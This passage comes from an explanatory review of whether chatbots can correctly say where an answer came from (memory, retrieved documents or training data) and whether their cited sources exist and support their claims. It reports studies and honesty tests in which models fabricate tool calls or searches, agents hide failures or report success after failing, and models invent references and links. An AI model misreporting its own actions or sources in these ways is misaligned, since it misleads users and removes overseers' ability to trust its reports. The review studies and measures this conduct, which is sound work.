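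A report of "context" might mean that the model used the document, or only that the document contained the answer. When the answer is "Tokyo", both are almost certainly true, since the model would not have given that answer without the document. When the answer is "Paris" and the document supports it, the model could have answered from memory. Nobody knows which source it used, yet the experiment counts "context" as the expected report. Afendulev and colleagues also computed the steering directions from runs with the same document and different instructions, but that comparison did not show whether the model had used the document or the document had only contained the answer.

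In three of the four models, transplanting only the question's entries changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. So most of the information behind the reports was present before the model wrote its answer. That information could be that the model had found a relevant sentence, or that it was about to use one. If it is only that the model had found one, a chatbot that fetches the Wikipedia article on Shannon but then writes a date it learned in training could wrongly report the article as its source.

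The experiment also can't show how often source reports are right in general. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of runs passed the filter for expected answers and reports, so unedited reports were usually as expected in these easy cases. But the models had only two replies to choose from, and a real answer may combine both sources. The researchers used one wording of the source question, and each conversation was shorter than 300 tokens. When they repeated the transplants with Wikipedia paragraphs, 97% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted entries, but here too the models could answer the questions from memory.

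The stored information may not last through a long conversation either. The researchers deleted the document but deliberately kept the entries stored for the question and answer. If a chatbot's operator removes old search results and the software recomputes the rest of the conversation, the new entries will contain no trace of those results. The model would then have to infer its source from the remaining text.

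### Models have limited knowledge of themselves

Research on introspection gives little reason to expect a model to report the source of an answer accurately when it has no specific trace of that source. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman had models play a game in which they could answer a question themselves or hand it to a teammate. A model with access to its own confidence should hand over the questions it tends to get wrong. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly before was at most 0.3, after accounting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Newer models generally did better.

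A model's statement that it knows something from training may also reflect how famous the subject is. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a test in which models said which of two names they recognized better. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the names were known among all the models tested, but barely at all with the model's own record on names it demonstrably knew. Shannon is so famous that any model could correctly assume its training covered him, but the same assumption would be much less reliable for a local politician.

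*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models giving them. A chatbot that gives the same explanation every time of where an answer came from may therefore be repeating a general belief about how chatbots work.

Models can also confuse what they have read with what they have produced. In one experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to say whether they had perceived or imagined an item. When the task required them to remember more, they correctly identified 66% of the perceived items and 48% of the imagined ones. A model must make a similar distinction to say whether its answer came from a search or from training, although the experiment did not use web pages.

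### Claims to have looked something up

OpenAI tests models' honesty about searching by taking away the search tool. In the test that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, a model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests.)

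*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models prompts that required a capability they lacked and measured how often each model avoided making something up. Earlier Claude models often wrote out a tool call and its result as if a command or database query had run. Mythos Preview instead said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

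Outside the laboratories, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared 13 models' answers with records of their tool calls. It reports how often a model fabricated tool use, but it counts only runs that ended in a wrong result.

| Model | Results published | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not acknowledging that search was unavailable | 1.6% |
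| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | The same | 77.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Making something up when it lacked a capability | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | The same | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | The same | 64.9% |
| Hermes 3 8B | April 2026 | Fabricating tool use in a run with a wrong result | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | April 2026 | The same | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | April 2026 | The same | 0% |

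These rates are comparable only within each test. In OpenAI's test, a model also fails if it answers from memory without mentioning the missing tool, even if it never claims to have searched. That differs from inventing a search, though it would mislead a user who asked for current information in much the same way.

The newest models fail these honesty tests much less often, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. It then updated the test, and the figures in the table, from an appendix added later in September, put the ratio at nearly fifty. With a time limit, Astra failed 2.5% to 3.3% of the time. Progress has also been uneven, since Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

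ChatGPT users may see different rates from those in the table because OpenAI ran its test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deceptive replies. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably did better in ChatGPT than 77.8% suggests. A related OpenAI test covers misleading statements during coding, including false claims about tool access and about checks that were never run. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, but OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty.

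### How a false claim arises

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes "agentic upward deception", in which agents hide a failure from the user and do something else without reporting it. The term comes from an analogy with employees who lie to their superiors. It suggests a motive to deceive, but an agent can make a false claim without one.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found that much of the fabrication came from how the model and the surrounding software interacted. The proprietary models produced 469 runs in which the result was wrong and no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request. The answer therefore presented a result that the model had only predicted. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software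 and in 93.5% with a more standard interface.

Models also report tool failures more honestly when the software marks them as failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as a failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. None of the nine prompts the researchers audited included instructions for handling a failed tool.

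Reports from individual users and small tests also illustrate the problem, but they can't show how common it is. *How do you know an LLM actually used its tools*, a forum post, describes asking Qwen3 for Apple's current stock price without giving it any tools. Qwen3 invented a tool called "get_stock_price" and confidently stated a price, while Llama 4 replied that it had no access to current prices. Another forum post, *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, describes 160 agent runs. Every agent that failed reported success, and only an independent check of the result revealed the error.

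### What a log can settle

All of these false claims concern actions, so a complete log can expose them. For search, *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a personal test project, compares a model's answer about how many sources it consulted with the number listed in the record that OpenAI's servers return. If the model's answer is twelve and the record lists one, the answer is wrong.

A log can also show that a search took place when the model denies it. In *Reproducible post-tool confabulation in the 2026 World Cup widget*, a ChatGPT user describes asking about the tournament and getting an answer based on a real search. When the user then asked "Simulation?", the model denied having searched and gave several incompatible explanations for its answer. This is a single user's report, but it is a reason not to take a chatbot's admission that it made something up as proof.

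A log is much less useful for checking a model's claims about what influenced its answer, because a model may search and then make little use of what it finds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which four search agents had evidence-use rates of only 24.7% to 32.2%. The agents increasingly searched for support for their own guesses.

Search results can also change an answer without supplying it. In the same experiment, the researchers removed from the search index every document that supported the right answer. The accuracy of one model, MiniMax M2.5, fell to 8.0%, compared with 44.5% without a search tool. The useless results had led it away from answers it could have given from memory. If asked for its source, such a model could truthfully mention the search or its own knowledge, but neither reply would explain how the search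 had changed its answer.

A final answer may also leave out doubts that the model expressed in its reasoning. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models by corrupting the results they received from their tools. On average, the models adopted the false content in 68.0% of the web search tests. In their written reasoning, they sometimes questioned a result or even gave the right answer, but they still passed on the corrupted version and rarely warned the user. A search log would match the model's account of what it did, but the user would not learn that the model had also produced the right answer. Because such accounts can be incomplete, other researchers have tried to identify an answer's source by probing the model's internal activity.

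## Can researchers identify the source from a model's internals or its training data?

Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from memory or context, but mainly in tests where only one of the two could have supplied it. When a web page repeats something the model already knew, none of the methods below can yet show which source the model used. Tracing a remembered answer to particular training documents is even harder. A search of the training data may find text that states the same fact, but the model could have learned it from other text.

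### Reading the source from a model's internal state

The simplest kind of probe, a *linear probe*, takes the model's state at one token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the state, $w$ is the probe's list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the probability that the answer came from memory. Suppose a state had only two entries, 2 and −1, and that the probe's weights were 1.5 and 0.5 and its constant −0.5. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Researchers find the weights by fitting the probe to many states for which they already know the answer's source. A probe this simple can do little computation, so if it succeeds, the model's state must already contain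 the information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

Fitting a probe requires answers whose source is certain, and these are hard to find because models have often already learned in training what their documents say. Brink and colleagues therefore built AttriWiki, a data set designed so that each answer has only one possible source. They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini pick up to three names from each passage. They then tested whether the model under study could produce each name without being shown it. For King Henry III, in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, one test asked who was king of England during the battle. In another, a character called Alice described the king but couldn't remember his name, and the model had to complete Bob's reply. The third test gave the model the passage up to the first mention of the name.

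If the model produced the name in any of the three tests, the researchers counted the name as known and deleted every mention of it from the passage. They then added an unfinished sentence leading up to the name, so the model could supply the name only from memory. If the model failed all three tests, they left the name in the passage for the model to read and deleted a different name, so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal the source. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B).

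Brink and colleagues score their probes with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two sources. Each F1 score combines the share of the probe's labels for that source that are right with the share of that source's answers that the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. Linear probes that combined the states from all layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Probes that used only the last layer scored about 0.84 at the first token.

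The probes were also at least 92% accurate on SQuAD, where each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and at least 95% accurate on WebQuestions, which has questions such as who developed general relativity and no paragraphs. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe that only detected whether the prompt included a paragraph would have got every question right. Brink and colleagues had removed the SQuAD questions that a model could answer without the paragraph, so SQuAD contained only context cases and WebQuestions only memory cases.

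### Does the probe detect the use of memory or only familiar names?

AttriWiki has a similar weakness. Its memory examples all concern names the model knows, and its context examples all concern names it doesn't. A probe could score well by detecting whether the model knows the name rather than where the answer came from. The passages also differ in wording. Those with unfamiliar names were more likely to include "towns" or "born in", and the others to include general words such as "countries". Classifiers that used only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67.

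Checking whether the name in the answer appears in the passage is an even simpler shortcut. It could separate the two classes almost perfectly, because the researchers deleted the known names and left the unknown ones in place.

Brink and colleagues ran other tests that help to separate these explanations. In all of them, the model already knew the fact:

| Text in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
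| An unrelated paragraph | The probe labelled 92% of answers as memory |
| An unrelated paragraph that happens to contain the answer | 72% accuracy |
| A paragraph that answers the question | The probe labelled 87% of answers as context |
| A false statement that contradicts what the model knows | Macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |

The test with false statements is the best evidence that the probe detects more than familiarity. A model that repeats the false statement has used the context, and one that gives its original answer has used its memory. The model knows the true fact in both cases, so a probe that detected only familiarity would have labelled nearly all of these answers as memory. An earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues, trained on such conflicts, scored only 0.64 to 0.76. But the new probe did badly on subjects that AttriWiki hardly covers, and its Mistral version scored 0.37 on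 facts about companies and their products.

The test with an unrelated paragraph that contains the answer checks whether the probe uses the simpler shortcut of detecting the answer in the prompt. The linear probe was right 72% of the time, so it does not rely only on this shortcut, although the answer's presence misled it fairly often. A more complex probe fell to 54%, about chance, despite doing slightly better than the linear one on AttriWiki. The researchers did not check that every paragraph was irrelevant, so some apparent errors may not be errors.

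It is less clear what the probe detects when both sources agree. The model may have used the paragraph or merely had it available, as in the experiment with Paris and Tokyo, so nobody knows how many of the answers the probe labelled as context came from the paragraph.

The labels can still help predict mistakes. When a model could answer from memory but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant paragraph, errors were up to 70% more common. When the answer required the paragraph but the model seemed to rely on memory, errors were about 30% more common.

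### Comparing a model with and without a document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, take on the harder case, in which the model may have seen the retrieved document during training. Their method is called Computational Reality Monitoring, after the psychological term for how people tell memories of real events from imagined ones. The model processes a request twice, once with the document in its context and once without it. In each layer, the researchers subtract one state from the other and reduce the difference to a single number:

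$$s_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}) \cdot v_\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most across a sample of 100 passages. A classifier then takes the numbers from 10 to 23 layers and predicts whether the document was in the model's training data.

Across nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. Older methods, which use only the probability the model assigns to the document's words, scored 0.55 to 0.60. The paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B are inconsistent, with 0.78 in the main result but 0.96 in later comparisons on the same data set.

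Even a perfect score would not show where an answer came from. A model can take its answer from a document in its context even if it was also trained on that document, and a document it wasn't trained on can prompt it to answer from similar material in its training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not certify which source an individual generation used".

### The dates of the documents may explain the result

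The method also may not detect training data at all. Many tests of *membership inference*, the task of working out whether a model trained on a given text, have a serious flaw. Yu and colleagues' main data set, WikiMIA, takes its training examples from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its other examples from pages dated 2023 or later, so the two groups differ in date as well as in whether the model trained on them.

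In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the two groups without using a language model. Their simple classifier, which used only which words a page contained, correctly identified 94.7% of the older pages and mistook 5% of the newer pages for older ones. At the same error rate, the best published method that examined a language model identified 43.2% of the older pages.

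The dates cause a second problem. As Das and colleagues point out, WikiMIA suits models trained between 2017 and 2023. The models that Yu and colleagues tested came out in 2024, so their training data may include the newer pages. Yu and colleagues give the two dates as March 2017 and February 2018, which would make their inclusion almost certain. If both groups were in the training data, the method must have separated them by some other difference, such as their age.

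Yu and colleagues ran several checks, but none removes the difference in age. When they compared pages on similar topics, the scores changed by less than 0.06, but the pages still came from different periods. Subtracting the model's state without the document doesn't solve the problem either, because the result still contains everything the document adds, including clues to its date.

The method also did well on BookMIA, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97. In that data set, the books outside the training data all came out in 2023 or later, and Das and colleagues' classifier scored 0.91 from the words alone.

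On a third data set, MIMIR, the method scored between 0.49 and 0.55, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to MIMIR's design, which they say compares training documents from one collection with Wikipedia pages or patents from elsewhere. But Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), who created MIMIR for *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, took both groups from the training and test sets of a public collection called the Pile, and compared documents from the same kind of source, such as Wikipedia pages with other Wikipedia pages. A difference in origin would also have made the groups easier to separate.

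MIMIR isn't a fair test of the method, though. Duan and colleagues designed it for models such as Pythia, which were trained on the Pile's training set but not its test set. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models may have been trained on both. The signal disappeared when both groups came from the same period, which fits the explanation based on dates, but it would also disappear if the labels were meaningless for these models.

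Other research suggests that the problem with dates is common. Duan and colleagues tested five older methods on Pythia models, and none had an AUROC above 0.6 except on computer code. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applied a membership test to two groups of Wikipedia pages, one of them from after 2023. Neither group was in the training data, but the test still told them apart, so it was detecting the pages' dates rather than membership. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between the items in the training data and those outside it in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked.

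*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer test. It uses models whose developers published the training data, its order and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers take a copy saved partway through and compare text already used to train it with text that came later in the order. The developers had shuffled the text beforehand, so the two groups have the same mix of dates and topics. Classifiers that used only the text scored 0.49 to 0.51, about chance, as they should when the groups match. Six older membership methods also did no better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

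*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that stronger membership inference methods can succeed, though they require training many extra models for comparison. Computational Reality Monitoring might also work on a fair test, but Yu and colleagues did not try it on Pythia or on OLMo, another model family that Wang and colleagues used. The developers of Llama and Qwen have not published the data that such a test needs.

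### Matching an answer to training text

If an answer came from training, the most direct way to look for its origin is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data. For the largest model it covered at launch, the system searches 3.2 billion documents totaling 4.6 trillion tokens.

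To make this fast, the researchers sort an index of every position in the training data, like a dictionary, by the text that follows each position. For each token in an answer, the system finds where the rest of the answer, starting from that token, would fall in this order. One of the two neighboring entries must share the longest run of tokens with that text, so a single lookup finds the longest match.

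Many matches are common phrases, such as "on the other hand". To find the more distinctive ones, the system computes a score for each matching phrase by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

$$\text{score} = f(w_1) \times f(w_2) \times \cdots \times f(w_n)$$

Long phrases and phrases with rare words have low scores. The system keeps the lowest-scoring phrases, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. In a test with real conversations, the average answer had 458 tokens, so the system would keep 23 phrases. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks the documents by how closely their words match the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

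In one example, an OLMo model wrote a sentence about the construction of the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents. A user could open those documents, and often the original web page, to check the claim. But a match shows only that the text was available during training, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", but added that a link made sense intuitively.

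The matching documents may also have nothing to do with the subject. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking a newer model in the family for a short biography of himself. The model falsely said he had co-founded a company called co:here and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about someone else, and none of the other documents it highlighted was about Willison either, so they could not explain the false claims.

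Exact matching can also miss the right document if the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming items such as variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens but much worse on those longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted a match. Exact matching would have the same difficulty if a model learned Shannon's birth date from a table and stated it in a sentence.

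Matches to training text may not cover the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgments by OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in its decisions, partly because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it.

### The text that states a fact may not be what taught it

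*Influence* methods estimate how much a training document affected an answer. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the document, but this would cost far too much. Researchers instead estimate the effect by checking whether training on the document would change the model's weights in a similar direction to training on the answer, as TracVC did for statements of confidence.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a version for facts called TrackStar:

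$$\text{influence} = \frac{g_d}{\lVert g_d \rVert} \cdot \frac{g_a}{\lVert g_a \rVert}$$

Here $g_d$ and $g_a$ are the changes for the document and the answer, after corrections that stop a few very large values from dominating. Dividing each change by its length leaves only its direction, so the score is the cosine similarity of the two changes.

Chang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages, then searched all of them for the passages most relevant to each of 5,415 facts. They checked whether the top ten included a passage that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

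| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, a search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar found passages that had more effect on the model. TrackStar had an advantage on the second measure, because its score is designed to estimate how much training on a passage affects the model. Still, passages that state a fact aren't always the ones that affect the model most. In a separate test, Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by an average of 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

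Some influential passages seem to help the model guess. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar ranked a passage about a professor, Alemayehu G. Mariam, as most influential, so the model may have inferred the city from an Ethiopian first name. Other results are probably TrackStar's errors. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar's top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

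There may therefore be no single page from which the model learned Shannon's birth date. Many pages state the date, and others may have indirectly made the model more likely to give it. TrackStar can also miss a page from which the model learned the fact early in training, because more training on that page would hardly change the finished model. The model in this study was weak by current standards, getting only about a third of a larger set of facts right. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact when models were larger or trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in today's models.

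Researchers have since used influence methods to study broader abilities. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who estimated how 5.68 million documents influenced Olmo 3's answers on four benchmarks. Literature had the strongest connection to social reasoning. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents. This is better evidence of cause than a match or an influence score alone, but it concerns a general ability rather than a single fact.

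### Training a model to name its sources

A developer could also train a model to cite the documents it learns from. Khalifa and colleagues developed this approach, called source-aware training, in 2024. The model learns identifiers for its training documents so that it can later give one with an answer. This could give users a source even when the model hasn't searched the web.

The method can't be added to an existing chatbot without more training, and by 2025 nobody had scaled it to trillions of tokens, according to Liu and colleagues. The model would also still generate the citation as text. Even if the citation named a real training document that states the fact, the model might have learned the fact from another one.

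### Who can use these methods?

Most chatbot users can't use any of these methods on the chatbot they normally talk to. Probes and Computational Reality Monitoring need access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can apply them only to models with open weights. Exact matching needs the training data, which the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish. Influence methods need both, as well as a lot of storage, with TrackStar's index for one fairly small model taking up 87 terabytes. Anyone can use OLMoTrace on Ai2's website, but it works only with Ai2's own models.

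The companies that run chatbots could use probes on their own models at little cost. When Brink and colleagues added a third model to AttriWiki, preparing the data cost $2.33 in fees, and they estimate that running each model took about ten hours on a single processor. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to each answer. When it suggests that the model did not use a page it retrieved, the chatbot could check the answer or search again. A company would need a new probe for each model, and often after retraining one. The probes also need to improve before they can handle ordinary conversations, since Brink and colleagues report that their method struggles when an answer does not center on a clear name.

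## Are the sources a chatbot cites real, and do they support what it says?

Links that a search system attaches to an answer usually lead to real pages, but a reference that a model writes from memory may name a paper that doesn't exist. In a 2025 test, GPT-4o invented a fifth of its references. Even a real page doesn't always support the sentence that cites it. In two 2026 audits of Google's AI-written search summaries, the cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims checked in one audit and about 43% in the other.

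A reader therefore has to check both whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. *MuninAI* (Li et al., 2026) treats these as separate questions.

### How a model produces a reference

When a model writes a reference from memory, it generates the authors, title, journal, year and page numbers token by token. It gets the format right because references follow strict formats that are common in training text. It can also fill in likely details, such as researchers who work on the subject and a journal that publishes such work. The result looks correct even if no paper matches all those details, and nothing in the process checks it against a library catalogue.

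*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models recalled titles most accurately and DOIs least accurately. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a code that identifies a paper, and a model can rarely work it out from the title or authors. One of those studies, by Niimi, found that models recalled often-cited papers more accurately, probably because the details of those papers appeared more often in the training text.

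When a chatbot searches the web, its software usually takes the link addresses from the search results, so the model doesn't have to recall them. The pages normally exist, or did when the search engine recorded them. But a model can also write an address itself, even with search results in its context, and it may then invent one.

These invented examples for Claude Shannon's birth show the main ways in which a citation can fail:

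| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A well-formatted reference to a biography that nobody wrote |
| The link is dead or wrong | A link that opens an error page or an article about another engineer |
| The page is real but lacks the claim | An article on information theory with no birth date |
| The page covers part of the sentence | An article with the date but not the town |
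| The page itself is wrong | An article that misprints 1916 as 1961 |

### Sources that do not exist

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews on mental health, without giving it any papers. They looked up all 176 references it gave in databases such as Google Scholar and PubMed.

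| Result | References | Share of all 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 35 | 20% |
| Real, with at least one wrong detail | 64 | 36% |
| Real and fully correct | 77 | 44% |

In total, 56% of the references were invented or flawed. The study's abstract gives the figure as "nearly two-thirds", perhaps because the researchers added 19.9% and 45.4%, although the second percentage covers only the 141 real references. The combined figure also includes errors of different severity. A reader can usually still find a real paper when its page number is wrong, but an invented reference leaves the claim with no source.

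GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, a heavily researched subject, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the idea that models recall well-known papers better, though each subject had only two reviews.

An invented reference can have a working DOI. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects. To check that a reference is real, a reader has to compare its title and authors with those on the linked page.

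Specialists miss invented references too. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found 50 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that each had at least one invented reference the reviewers had not flagged. GPTZero later found more than 100 invented references in published papers from another conference, NeurIPS. According to *MuninAI*, a large audit estimated that preprints and journal articles from 2025 contained about 146,000 invented references.

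The studies that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reviews consistently found fewer invented references and fewer wrong details when systems looked papers up in reliable databases. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found general web search a less complete remedy in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, which checked about 23,000 links from ten systems with search. If a link failed to open, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and counted the link as dead if they found one and invented if they didn't. In the table, which covers half of the systems, "deep research" refers to products that run many searches and write long reports.

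| System | Links checked | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

All the broken links from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models were invented addresses, not pages that had since disappeared. A search engine's records always include some pages that no longer exist, so this pattern suggests that the models wrote some addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results. Gemini's deep research product gave 113 links per question and had the highest rate of invented links, so a long list of sources was not a sign of quality.

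Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but some errors would make the rates too high. For example, a real page would count as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Dead links and wrong pages

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, is the best-known early audit of AI search. It tested whether products could find a page at all. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked eight AI search products for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the article among the first three results.

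The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, sometimes after it had identified the right article.

The wrong answers rarely sounded doubtful. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 answers, so at least 119 of the wrong answers included no such signal. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined to answer less often.

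Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt. The researchers ran each query only once, and some of the publishers had blocked the products' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The test is good evidence that in early 2025 a confident answer with a link could be wrong, but its error rates don't apply to ordinary questions or to today's products.

Software can catch many dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a tool that tests whether a link opens, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% for GPT-5.1 is probably too low, because invented links alone made up 1.8% of its links in the same results. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a site blocked automated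 visits.

A tool that only checks whether links work can't detect one that leads to the wrong page. In one answer that Radio France collected in June 2025, Gemini attributed several remarks to a Radio France program, but the video it linked to, from the British newspaper The Telegraph, contained none of them.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

The Radio France example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of four chatbots. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. These problems included missing sources and claims that the cited source did not support. The prompts asked the chatbots to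 use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible, which may have encouraged them to credit it falsely.

The BBC had run a similar audit earlier. Between its two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Sourcing was only one of the criteria, so citations may have improved by more or less than that.

Newer studies check individual claims. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran trending searches, mostly about sports and entertainment, in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 of the summaries that Google places above its search results. An AI model split the summaries into 98,020 single facts and compared each with the text of every page its summary cited. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

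| Verdict | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m.; a cited page gave that time for 2025 |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024; one cited page gave 2023 |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; a cited page described a flyby |
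| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to the 11% of claims that the cited pages did not support. Some of these claims may have had support on social media and video sites, whose pages the researchers did not read. If those pages had supported every missing or contradicted claim in the summaries that cited them, the failure rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed before the researchers saved them.

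A second audit of the same Google product found much weaker support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians wrote the grading criteria. After correcting for the automatic checker's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the cited statements, with a margin of error of about 12 points. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The summary advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

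Another 21% of all statements in the summaries were factual claims with no citation. Summaries with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (18%) than for low-risk ones (6%).

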